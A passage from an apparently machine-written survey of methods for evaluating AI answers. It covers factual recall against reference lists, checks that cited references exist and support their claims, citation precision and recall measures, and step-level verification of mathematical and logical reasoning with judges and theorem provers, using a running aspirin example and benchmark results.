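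GAMUT has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. Its errors were mostly omissions, since it missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. When Chen and colleagues named the object in the question, Gemini's score rose to 73.7%, so part of the difficulty was recognizing the object in the photograph. The comparison leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so these scores no longer show the best that models can do.

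Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and rubrics, which people then revised, and served as the main judge. Chen and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Opus 4.8 and got the same ranking and the same score for Gemini, 58.7%. This is good evidence that Gemini didn't favor its own answers when judging. But both judges used the same rubrics, so the result doesn't show whether the rubrics favor facts that Gemini tends to mention. Repeating the grading with rubrics drafted by another model would test that.

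### Old lists and one-sided answers

Reference facts can become outdated without changing the scores based on them. Liu and colleagues saved the web pages used as evidence in FactRBench so that other researchers could repeat their results. One of their example questions is why English isn't the official language of the United States. A model replied that the country had no official language at the federal level but gave no reasons. It scored 100% for precision and 33.7% for recall. In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order designating English as the official language. A judge that relied on older pages would still accept the model's reply and mark down an answer that said English is now the official language.

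The aspirin list has the same weakness. A list completed in 2017 couldn't have included ASPREE's main results, which appeared in 2018, and might have included older advice in favor of aspirin. Evaluators still have a good reason to keep saved evidence, because it makes scores comparable. They can record a date and a source for each fact, review the facts most likely to change, such as guidelines, and regrade all the answers after changing the list.

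Even with a current list, a one-sided answer can score high. Suppose the evaluator replaces the dosage with a fact in aspirin's favor: fewer people on aspirin died of cardiovascular disease, though the difference could be due to chance. An answer with only the four facts against aspirin has an unweighted recall of 0.8. It may well reach the right conclusion, but readers won't learn why some people still disagree. An answer with only the fact in aspirin's favor has a recall of 0.2, but an answer that gave only the favorable facts would score higher if the list had more of them.

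The evaluator can show this by grouping the facts by the conclusion they support and reporting recall for each group. The first answer then includes 4 of the 4 facts against aspirin and 0 of the 1 in its favor. The groups don't need equal weight, since the evidence on the two sides isn't equally strong.

Dejl and colleagues tested their methods on two data sets containing passages that contradict each other and answers that reflect only some of them. A good method should report the other side as missing. But their scores don't account for how reliable each passage is. If the background texts include a website claiming that aspirin is harmless, an answer can lose points for omitting that claim. The evaluator therefore has to remove unreliable sources before listing the facts an answer should include, or mark their claims as ones a good answer should reject.

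## Checking that cited sources exist and support the claims

An evaluator can judge the reliability of a source only if the source exists, and language models sometimes cite papers that nobody wrote. They also cite real papers under the wrong title, link to pages that have disappeared, and attach sound sources to claims that those sources don't support. An evaluator who checks an answer's citations has five questions to settle:

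1. Does the cited work exist?
2. Are its title, authors, year and other details right?
3. Does the link open?
4. Does the source support the claim?
5. Does any claim lack a citation that it needs?

Programs can answer most of the first three questions by looking things up. The fourth requires reading the source, which public voters seem to skip, since they rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

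### Looking up a reference

A program can check whether a cited paper exists by searching scholarly databases. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first splits the reference into title, authors, year and any identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that a publisher gives a paper. The program then searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex in turn, and searches the web if none of them has a good match.

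A good match has a similar title. The program counts the edits needed to turn one title into the other, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single character:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer title

Suppose an answer cites one of the ASPREE papers as "Effect of Aspirin on All-Cause Mortality in the Elderly". The real title has "Healthy" before "Elderly" and is 62 characters long without punctuation. Restoring the missing word and its space takes eight edits, so the similarity is 1 − 8/62, or 0.87. A program with a cut-off of 0.9 would reject this reference, although a cardiologist would recognize the paper.

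An invented reference can also include a real title or a working link, so a matching title isn't enough to show that the reference is real. A language model compares the whole reference with the record the search found and scores the match from 0 to 10. A score below 1.25 means that no such work seems to exist. Scores from 1.25 up to 7.25 mean that the work is real but some details are wrong, and higher scores mean that the reference is correct. The model doesn't have to remember the paper, because it is given the record.

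Khajavi and colleagues tested the program on 982 physics citations. They left 356 unchanged and had GPT-4o-mini corrupt the rest, either by altering a detail or by making up a reference to a plausible paper that doesn't exist. They used 190 citations to choose the cut-offs, and the program reached a macro-F1 of 88.7% on the other 792. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and worked examples, reached 82.9%. GPT-5.4 reached 62.7% without search or examples, and 73.1% with search.

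The program detected invented papers with an F1 of 98.3%, but scored only 81.7% on real papers cited with wrong details, where it has to distinguish a wrong author from an abbreviated one. The test may overstate its performance, because 85% of the original references link to a single large preprint server, where papers are easier to find than history or law references would be.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) uses only two labels, real and fake. Its system marks a reference as fake if it finds no matching record or if any main detail conflicts with the record. It allows some variation in how authors' names are written and some leeway for preprints later published in a journal. A reference to a real paper with one wrong word in the title can therefore get the same label as an invented one, so the label doesn't help an editor decide whether to correct the reference or delete it.

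One study tested several systems on 2,500 references with planted errors and 3,586 sound ones, then on 467 faulty and 2,889 sound references from real manuscripts and scholarly records. GPTZero is a commercial detection tool.

| System | Detection rate, planted errors | False-alarm rate, same set | Detection rate, natural errors | False-alarm rate, same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
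| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

Shi and colleagues argue that their planted errors resemble natural ones, because GPTZero caught 72.4% of the faulty references in both sets. But that comparison leaves out the sound references. GPTZero's false-alarm rate on these rose from 17.4% in the planted set to 47.0% in the natural set, and GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 47.7%. The sound references in the planted set came from tidy database entries. Real reference lists have abbreviations, missing fields and typing errors, which probably explains many of the false alarms.

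When most references are sound, even a false-alarm rate of 5.2% produces many false alarms. CiteAudit flagged 593 of the references from real sources, but 149 (a quarter) of the flagged references were sound. Someone should check a flagged reference by hand before accusing its author.

### How often models invent references

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 fields of computer science. They compared only titles, with a similarity cut-off of 0.9. Half of the 331,809 references they could extract had no match. The unmatched share ranged from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for one of Tencent's Hunyuan models. When the team checked 400 of the unmatched references by hand, 392 were invalid.

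These rates don't describe everyday use, because each prompt asked for 10, 20 or 30 references with no argument for them to support. Xu and colleagues call the results a controlled baseline. The rate also rose with the date on the reference, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025, presumably because the models' training data contained few papers from the final year it covered.

Invalid references are much rarer in published papers. The team ran the same program on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 references, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them. More than half, 1,301, were valid, and another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid; 603 of these were untraceable and 136 had wrong details.

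Invalid references appeared in 1.07% of the papers. The figure was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Language models may well explain the rise, but people also make such errors. Sixteen of the papers contained the same invalid reference to a paper on a method called AugMix, which suggests that authors copied it from one another.

To estimate how many errors the program had missed, Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references it had passed and found none. The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or some 16,000 of the 2.2 million references.

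Xu and colleagues also asked the 13 models to judge 100 references, half of them valid, with web search enabled. The average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Khajavi and colleagues measured 74% to 82% for three other models with search, even though those models had three labels to choose from. The test sets may explain much of the gap. Xu and colleagues took their references from the audit of published papers, so some of the valid ones may be references that their program had already misclassified.

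### Invented addresses and dead pages

A cited link that doesn't open may be invented, or its page may have since disappeared. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguished these cases by requesting each address and looking up the ones that failed in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. They took an archived copy as evidence that the page had once existed, and counted the address as invented if there was none.

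They applied this to about 23,000 addresses from ten systems. Two were deep research agents, which search many sources and write a long report with citations, and the other eight were ordinary models with web search. The table shows four of the ten.

| System | Did not open | Counted as invented | Counted as dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
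| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The two kinds of failure call for different repairs. Dead pages suggest that the system searched but used an out-of-date index, as OpenAI's agent seems to have done. GPT-4.1 had no dead pages, which would make sense if it generated some addresses instead of retrieving them, though Rao and colleagues couldn't inspect the system to confirm this. The GPT-4.1 result is based on only about 18 failures among 336 addresses.

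The paper calls its rates of invented pages lower bounds, but a real page that disappeared before the archive saved a copy also counts as invented, which pushes the rates up. The paper acknowledges this in a note, so "lower bound" seems too strong.

Some pages exist but block automated requests. In a second set of 168,021 URLs, these pages, many of them from academic publishers, accounted for 6.6% to 17.0% of each model's links. Rao and colleagues didn't count them as failures because nearly all were live when they tried them in a real browser.

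Models can repair many bad links if they have a tool for checking them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models such a tool to use as they wrote, the share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. A model could also pass this check by replacing a dead link with a working link to a useless page, so somebody still has to read the linked pages.

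### Citation recall and citation precision

The standard measures of citation support come from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which presents a benchmark called ALCE. To see how they work, suppose an answer makes three true claims about ASPREE, with four citations to three sources: the ASPREE papers on bleeding and on mortality, and an unrelated study of blood-pressure tablets. A checker has compared every claim with every source.

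| Claim | Bleeding paper | Mortality paper | Blood-pressure study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin raised the rate of major bleeding | Cited, supports | Not cited, no support | Cited, no support |
| 558 people died on aspirin and 494 on placebo | Not cited, no support | Cited, supports | Not cited, no support |
| Median follow-up was 4.7 years | Not cited, supports | Not cited, supports | Cited, no support |

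Citation recall is the share of claims whose citations, taken together, fully support them. The first two claims pass and the third fails, so recall is 2/3.

Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claims. A citation passes if its claim has full support and the citation isn't irrelevant. Gao and colleagues call a citation irrelevant when it can't support the claim alone and the other citations support the claim just as well without it. The citation of the blood-pressure study for the first claim fails because it is irrelevant by this rule, and the study's citation for the third claim fails because that claim has no support. Two of the four citations pass, so precision is 0.5.

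Under this measure, a claim's citations count together, so sources can pass even if each supports only part of the claim. If each of the two ASPREE papers gave only one of the figures in the sentence "In the placebo group, 184 people had heart attacks and 494 people died", the papers would fully support it only in combination. Removing either paper would leave part of the sentence unsupported, so both citations would count as relevant and pass. A checker who tested the papers one at a time, and accepted only full support, would wrongly mark the sentence as unsupported.

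The rule handles partial support less well, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If a third source gave both figures, it would support the sentence by itself. An answer that cited the third source and the paper on heart attacks would then lose a point for the paper, even though the paper supports half the sentence. A sentence with nine correct details and one wrong date scores zero, and so do all its citations.

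A model can also get high citation scores with answers that contain little information. Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the answers covered few of the expected facts, so an evaluator should report factual recall alongside citation scores.

### Grades of support

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organizers replaced the yes/no verdict with three grades: full support (1 point), partial support (0.5) and no support (0). Weighted precision is the total points divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the same total divided by the number of sentences.

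Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has one citation that partly supports it, for 0.5 points, the second has one that fully supports it, for 1 point, and the third has none. Dividing the total of 1.5 points by the two citations gives a precision of 0.75, and dividing it by the three sentences gives a recall of 0.5, so a sentence without a citation lowers only the recall.

Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and the assessors didn't have time to read them all, so they judged only the first. In the table of ASPREE claims, the sentence on bleeding would get full marks if the bleeding paper came first and none if the blood-pressure study did. Judging one passage at a time also means two sources can't combine to support a sentence.

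### How far judges agree with people

Thakur and colleagues also compared human assessors with GPT-4o on 45 entries' answers to 36 questions. When the assessors worked from scratch, their grade matched GPT-4o's in 56% of 6,742 cases.

| Grade | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

If GPT-4o and the assessors had assigned grades at random in these proportions, they would have matched about 34% of the time, so 56% agreement is modest. GPT-4o was also more lenient, grading citations as unsupported about half as often as the assessors did, so an evaluator who relied on it would miss many bad citations.

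In a second condition, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of the increase may come from assessors accepting grades they would not have chosen themselves. The two conditions also used different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

The human grades aren't a perfect standard either. In a study of the disagreements, a third person reassessed 537 cases and agreed more with GPT-4o (Cohen's κ of 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Thakur and colleagues take the result as a sign that model judges can be a reliable alternative, but both values are low, and a single extra reader can't show who was right.

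Human and automatic grading agreed more closely on rankings than on individual grades. Kendall's τ between the two rankings of the 45 entries was above 0.79, which means roughly 90% of pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. GPT-4o may therefore be good enough for choosing between two systems, but not for judging whether a particular citation is sound.

### A table of claims and sources

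Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compare every claim in an answer with every source the answer lists, as in the table of ASPREE claims. They record the results in two matrices, grids of ones and zeros with a row for each claim and a column for each source. The citation matrix shows which sources the answer cites for each claim, and the factual support matrix shows which sources actually support it. Five of the framework's eight measures come from these grids:

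- Citation accuracy is the share of citations that support their claim.
- Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting claim-source pairs that the answer cites.
- Unsupported statements are the share of relevant claims that no listed source supports.
- Uncited sources are the share of listed sources that the answer never cites.
- Source necessity is the share of listed sources needed to support all the claims that have support.

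In the ASPREE example, citation accuracy is 2/4. Thoroughness is also 2/4, because the answer cites two of the four supporting pairs. No claim is unsupported, since both ASPREE papers contain the follow-up time for which the answer cites the blood-pressure study. Citation recall counted that claim as a failure without showing how to fix it. The grids show that the editor only has to move a citation.

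The other three measures concern the text: whether an answer to a debatable question gives only one side, whether it does so very confidently, and how much of the answer addresses the question.

Each cell covers a single source, so a judge who requires full support will miss claims that need two sources together. Source necessity, as the paper describes it, can also overstate the number of sources an answer needs. If two sources each support the same two claims, one source is enough, but the method counts two because it finds the smallest set of claims and sources that includes the claim or the source from every supporting pair.

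In August 2025, Venkit and colleagues collected answers to 303 questions from several public systems.

| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant claims that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
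| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

One paper summarizes citation accuracy as 40% to 80% across systems, although GPT-5 with ordinary web search falls below that range. The paper's text also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, while its table gives 50.3%. Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a system's citations. More than half of the citations from Perplexity's agent were sound, but it cited a source only about once in every five statements, and almost none of its relevant claims had support anywhere in its list of sources.

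A judge, GPT-5 by default, filled in the support grid with about 80,000 verdicts. On 100 of these tasks, its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. A difference of a few points between two systems therefore means little, but a gap as large as that between 12.5% and 97.5% is unlikely to come from the judge alone.

### Pages the checker cannot read

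Venkit and colleagues couldn't retrieve about 15% of the sources, because the pages were missing or behind paywalls, and they left these out of the calculations. Choices about how to treat such sources can noticeably change the score.

Suppose an answer has 20 citations, of which 12 support their claims, five don't, and three lead to paywalled papers. Accuracy is 12/17, or 0.71, if the evaluator excludes the paywalled papers, and 12/20, or 0.60, if the evaluator counts them as failures. It would be 15/20, or 0.75, if all three supported their claims. Reporting "between 0.60 and 0.75, with three unread" is more honest than choosing one of these figures.

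The abstract of a paywalled paper is often free and may be enough to confirm a main result. It usually isn't enough to check a claim about a subgroup or a side effect, so the evaluator should record which part of the paper the checker read.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

The most recent comparison, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026), from the consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models as deep research agents. A program extracted each claim and its link from the models' reports and checked whether the link opened. A judge decided whether the linked page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

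| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who checks that a few links lead to sensible pages will learn very little about whether those pages support the claims. For GPT-5.4, only one of 2,159 link checks failed, but fewer than half of its links supported the claim.

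Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of the links still opened and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when combining many sources.

The way the program assigns citations could also explain part of this decline. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If longer searches lead to longer passages, each citation has to support more sentences, and the score falls even if the model is no less careful. Onweller and colleagues don't separate the two explanations.

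The absolute figures also need some caution. The judge gave no credit in uncertain cases and tested each source separately. The team adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how often the judge's verdicts matched human ones. The paper mentions 130 queries, but its success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, fit 30 queries per model much better.

None of the studies in this section covers a model from the second half of 2026. Newer models may do better, particularly on links, which existing tools can repair.

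### Claims that need a citation

A citation checker that starts from the list of references will miss claims that have no reference. The evaluator also has to go through the claims and decide which ones need a source.

Gao and colleagues count every sentence without a citation as a failure, on the grounds that almost all the sentences in their models' answers contained information that needed one. The TREC assessors did the same. This rule is simple, but it penalizes a closing sentence that only repeats claims the answer has already supported. Venkit and colleagues avoid some unwarranted penalties by first removing statements that don't address the question, such as greetings. Failing every uncited sentence also creates an incentive to add unnecessary citations.

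*ReportBench* (2025) tests deep research agents on topics from expert-written survey articles and uses those articles as the standard. It compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited statements by looking for evidence on the web. The commercial agents covered more and had better factual support than ordinary models, but still made false statements and cited too much.

This separation lets the evaluator record whether an uncited claim is true without treating it as sourced. In the original aspirin answer, "cardiovascular disease is a leading cause of death at this age" has no citation, but it is true and widely known, so most readers would accept it without one. The advice to take aspirin every day also has no citation, and readers need to know where that advice comes from. An evaluator could reasonably require citations for figures, research findings, quotations and advice,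 and should write the rule down before grading.

### Supported, true, and actually used

Citation scores measure whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. In an experiment on research reports, described below, false claims that came with citations did not change the citation scores. To find out whether a claim is true, an evaluator has to check evidence beyond the cited page.

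A source can also support a claim without being where the model got it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then had a program attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. ChatGPT hadn't been shown these passages, so even the ones that supported a sentence weren't its source. The answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as when ChatGPT was given passages first (38.3% compared with 40.4%), but citation recall was much lower (26.7% compared with 73.6%).

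If a model generates aspirin advice from its training and adds a matching citation afterwards, the advice won't change when the source is corrected. This hardly matters to a reader who only wants to confirm the bleeding figures, since the paper contains them either way. It matters more to someone who wants to know how the model will behave when the evidence changes.

Neither citation recall nor a table of claims and sources can show whether a model relied on the source it cites. An evaluator with access to the system's records can at least check whether the model opened the cited page before writing the claim, although opening a page doesn't prove that the model relied on it. A stronger test is to change a fact in the source and ask the question again. If the number of people on aspirin who had a major bleed is changed from 361 to 265 and the model still writes 361, the figure came from somewhere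 else.

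## Checking the steps of mathematical and logical reasoning

A model can take every figure from the right source and still make a mistake when it calculates with them. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 people on aspirin have a major bleed, compared with 30 of every 1,000 on placebo, which is close to the rates in ASPREE. Somebody asks how many people would have to take aspirin for one extra person to have a major bleed, and a model replies:

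> 1. Aspirin causes 40 − 30 = 10 extra major bleeds per 1,000 people.
> 2. The extra risk for each person is 10 / 1,000 = 0.1.
> 3. So there is one extra major bleed for every 1 / 0.1 = 100 people who take aspirin.

The final answer is right, but the second and third lines are both wrong. Ten divided by 1,000 is 0.01, and 1 divided by 0.1 is 10. The two errors cancel, so an evaluator who checks only the final answer would give full marks. But a doctor who quoted the second line would tell patients that aspirin causes an extra major bleed in one person in ten.

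*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a solution with the right answer contains a faulty step. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from four collections, and experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics checked each step.

| Collection | Level | Solutions with a right answer but a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
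| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

Few of these faults will cancel out like the two above. The experts also marked unwarranted assumptions and missing justifications, which can leave the answer unchanged. On the hardest collection, a right answer was about as useful as a coin toss for judging whether the reasoning was sound, though the models are old and the exact percentages have surely changed.

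### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench also tests judges. For each of its 3,400 solutions, the judge must identify the first wrong step or report that every step is correct.

One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The answer is 152. The solution being checked correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. Its first error is to replace 208° with 180° − 208° = −28°, on the grounds that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), when the two have opposite signs. It then turns cos(−28°) into cos 28°, which is valid in itself but starts from a wrong value. Experts could disagree about whether to call that step correct, so Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error.

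The experts often disagreed. Three checked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. They acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include particularly hard problems, so the test is probably easier than checking solutions in practice. They also dropped the few solutions where the experts found no error but the final answer didn't match the answer key, which can itself be wrong.

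The score combines two accuracies, a and b. The first is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the correct step, and the second is the share of sound solutions that it passes. Their harmonic mean has the same form as the F1 score for precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

Here are three imaginary judges:

| Judge | a | b | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every solution | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
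| Passes every solution | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags some solutions | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The first judge identifies the faulty step in 70% of the flawed solutions, but it also objects to every sound one. Its accuracy on sound solutions is therefore b = 0, and multiplying by b makes the score zero. An ordinary average would give the judge 0.35 even though it calls every solution flawed. The accuracy on flawed solutions is also stricter than a detection rate, because a judge that flags a flawed solution but blames the wrong step gets no credit.

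In December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Zheng and colleagues also tested process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution. The best, which the team trained on human step labels, scored 56.5, and another, Math-Shepherd, scored 31.5. Math-Shepherd's developers had labeled each step automatically, by estimating how often that step led to the right final answer. If a model makes both decimal mistakes every time it solves the aspirin problem, this method will wrongly label both lines correct.

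Researchers still use ProcessBench to compare reward models. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model that learned from automatic labels again scored very low, and a model with additional large-scale training on individual steps had the highest overall score. These scores don't show how well the latest general-purpose models do, and o1-mini had already scored so high that they had little room to improve. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the reasoning as elementary in both ProcessBench and PRMBench, another early test for process reward models (Mingyang Song and colleagues, 2025).

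A more recent test prevents judges from relying on the final answer. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) took questions about images that several models answered correctly. They inserted one error into a solution, such as a misread image, a circular argument or a mistake in the units, but kept the final answer correct. For each of 738 pairs, the judge sees the faulty solution next to the version without the error and picks the better one. Like the paired scores for medical notes, the results don't give a false-alarm rate for single solutions.

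### Judging whole proofs

Many olympiad problems ask for a proof, so a correct final answer earns little credit without the argument. Naik and colleagues used three collections of proofs that models had written and human experts had graded. Two have grades from 0 to 7, and the team counted only a 7 as correct. The third has yes/no labels. The judges saw the problem and the proof, but no reference solution or grading guide.

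The team tested two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller models that anyone can download. Balanced accuracy, which gives flawed and sound proofs equal weight, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 flawed and 100 sound proofs, the weakest model would give about 47 wrong verdicts and the strongest about 25.

Naik and colleagues asked each model to judge the same proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts matched. Smaller models trailed frontier models by up to 25 percentage points on this measure of consistency. If a judge accepts a proof once and rejects it another time, one of those verdicts must be wrong, so an evaluator can detect the error without knowing which verdict is correct.

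Most of the difference in accuracy came from flawed proofs that the smaller models accepted. On average, their miss rate was 13.3 percentage points higher than that of the frontier models, while false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues read the misses and found two common patterns. In one, the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. In the other, it identified a gap, supplied the missing argument itself and passed the proof.

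Using a stricter prompt as a remedy can do more harm than good. When one prompt required judges to check the proof step by step, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points because it rejected so many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge reading one step at a time may miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem.

They then had Claude Code, a programming agent, write and refine prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the smaller models. This produced twelve prompts, each with a different strategy. One told the judge to look for conclusions that don't follow, and another told it to try to disprove each lemma, or intermediate result, with a simple counterexample. A third made use of the gap-filling habit by asking the judge to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needed repairs. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the actual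 error. (The paper's introduction says five proofs were missed, not three.) With the strictest prompt alone, the model found the error in 108.

A judge can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. When two other small models used the twelve prompts, about 15% of the errors they reported didn't match the error on the team's list. GPT-5 Mini had written that list, and the team checked only 15 of its 140 entries by hand, so some of the mismatches may come from mistakes in the list.

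Naik and colleagues built a voting scheme in which the judge answers a general grading prompt five times and seven specialized prompts once each. A proof passes if at least eight of the twelve verdicts are favorable. Requiring all twelve to be favorable would reject too many sound proofs, because individual prompts flagged up to 37.3% of them. On one collection, the scheme raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The paper's abstract gives the largest gain in accuracy as 9.1 points, slightly less than the 9.7 points these figures imply.

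Naik and colleagues conclude that proof checking doesn't require a frontier model. Their results support this for olympiad proofs, but they compared twelve calls to a small model with a single call to a large one. They tuned the prompts on 200 proofs from one collection, so the gains on the other two collections are better evidence, although they also used 400 further proofs to choose the final version. Even after the improvement, Qwen3.5-35B would get about one verdict in seven wrong if flawed and sound proofs were equally common.

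### A step with a missing premise

A theorem prover is a program that works out whether one formal statement follows from others. It can't fill a gap out of generosity, because it uses only the premises it receives. Suppose a model gives this advice:

> People over 70 with no history of heart disease should not start daily aspirin. Maria is 74, so she should not start daily aspirin.

An evaluator, or a second model, first translates the argument into first-order logic, a notation for statements about things and their properties:

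- Rule: for every x, if Over70(x) and NoHeartDisease(x), then ShouldNotStart(x).
- Fact: Over70(Maria).
- Step to check: ShouldNotStart(Maria).

The prover assumes the opposite of the step, that ShouldNotStart(Maria) is false, and looks for a contradiction with the rule and the fact. It finds none, because Maria may have had a heart attack, in which case the rule doesn't apply to her and all the statements can be true together. The step therefore doesn't follow.

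If the evaluator adds NoHeartDisease(Maria), the rule implies ShouldNotStart(Maria), which contradicts the assumption, so the prover accepts the step. The advice may have been right for Maria even without this addition, but the argument for it was incomplete without her medical history.

### From sentences to formal logic

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MATP, a system that checks reasoning steps automatically. A language model translates the premises, every step and the conclusion into formal logic, and the theorem prover Vampire labels each step true, false or unknown. "Unknown" means that the premises neither prove nor refute the step. MATP then looks for a set of correct steps that together lead to the conclusion, since a chain of true statements can still fail to establish it.

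In tests on 10,830 pieces of reasoning from ten models, MATP beat prompt-only judges by more than 42 points of macro-F1 at classifying individual steps. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the right conclusion even though two of its steps had no support and a third contradicted the premises.

Most of MATP's failures came from the translation. More than 99% of translations were correct on two collections of simple, artificial sentences, but accuracy was lower on a third collection with more natural language. The system also retries a translation when the prover's result for the conclusion doesn't match the known answer, which helps in an experiment but isn't possible when the answer is unknown. It also skips hedged statements, such as "Wren is not necessarily a gorpus", which are hard to translate but may be what distinguishes a careful argument from a careless one.

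*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the prover Prover9 to test whether each step follows from the premises the model cites for it, whereas MATP tests each step against all the premises in the problem. If Maria's clean history appears elsewhere in the problem but the model doesn't cite it, MATP will accept the step, while LogicGraph will reject it as an "insufficient premise" error. LogicGraph's stricter rule is better for finding bad arguments, and MATP's looser rule is better for finding statements that the problem's premises don't support.

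LogicGraph has 900 problems, each with 2 to 19 valid routes to the same conclusion. In one problem, Emma can enter a vault by using a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. Removing either of the two premises behind the escort route breaks that route, but the conclusion still follows by the others. A prover can accept all the valid routes, whereas an evaluator with a single reference proof might wrongly mark down a route that differs from it. Wu and colleagues found that models often invented intermediate statements to force a connection to the target conclusion.

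They compared their checker with human experts:

| Checker | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, shown a reference | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, shown a reference | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 translation plus Prover9, no reference | 98.8% | 95.2% |

This lead is impressive, but the test problems favor the winning method. Wu and colleagues generated each problem in formal logic and then turned it into English, so each was certain to have a clean formal version. They also gave the translator examples pairing such sentences with their formal versions. Ordinary text, such as a paragraph about aspirin, isn't generated from formal logic, so the translator has no original formal version to recover.

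### Proofs that need no translation

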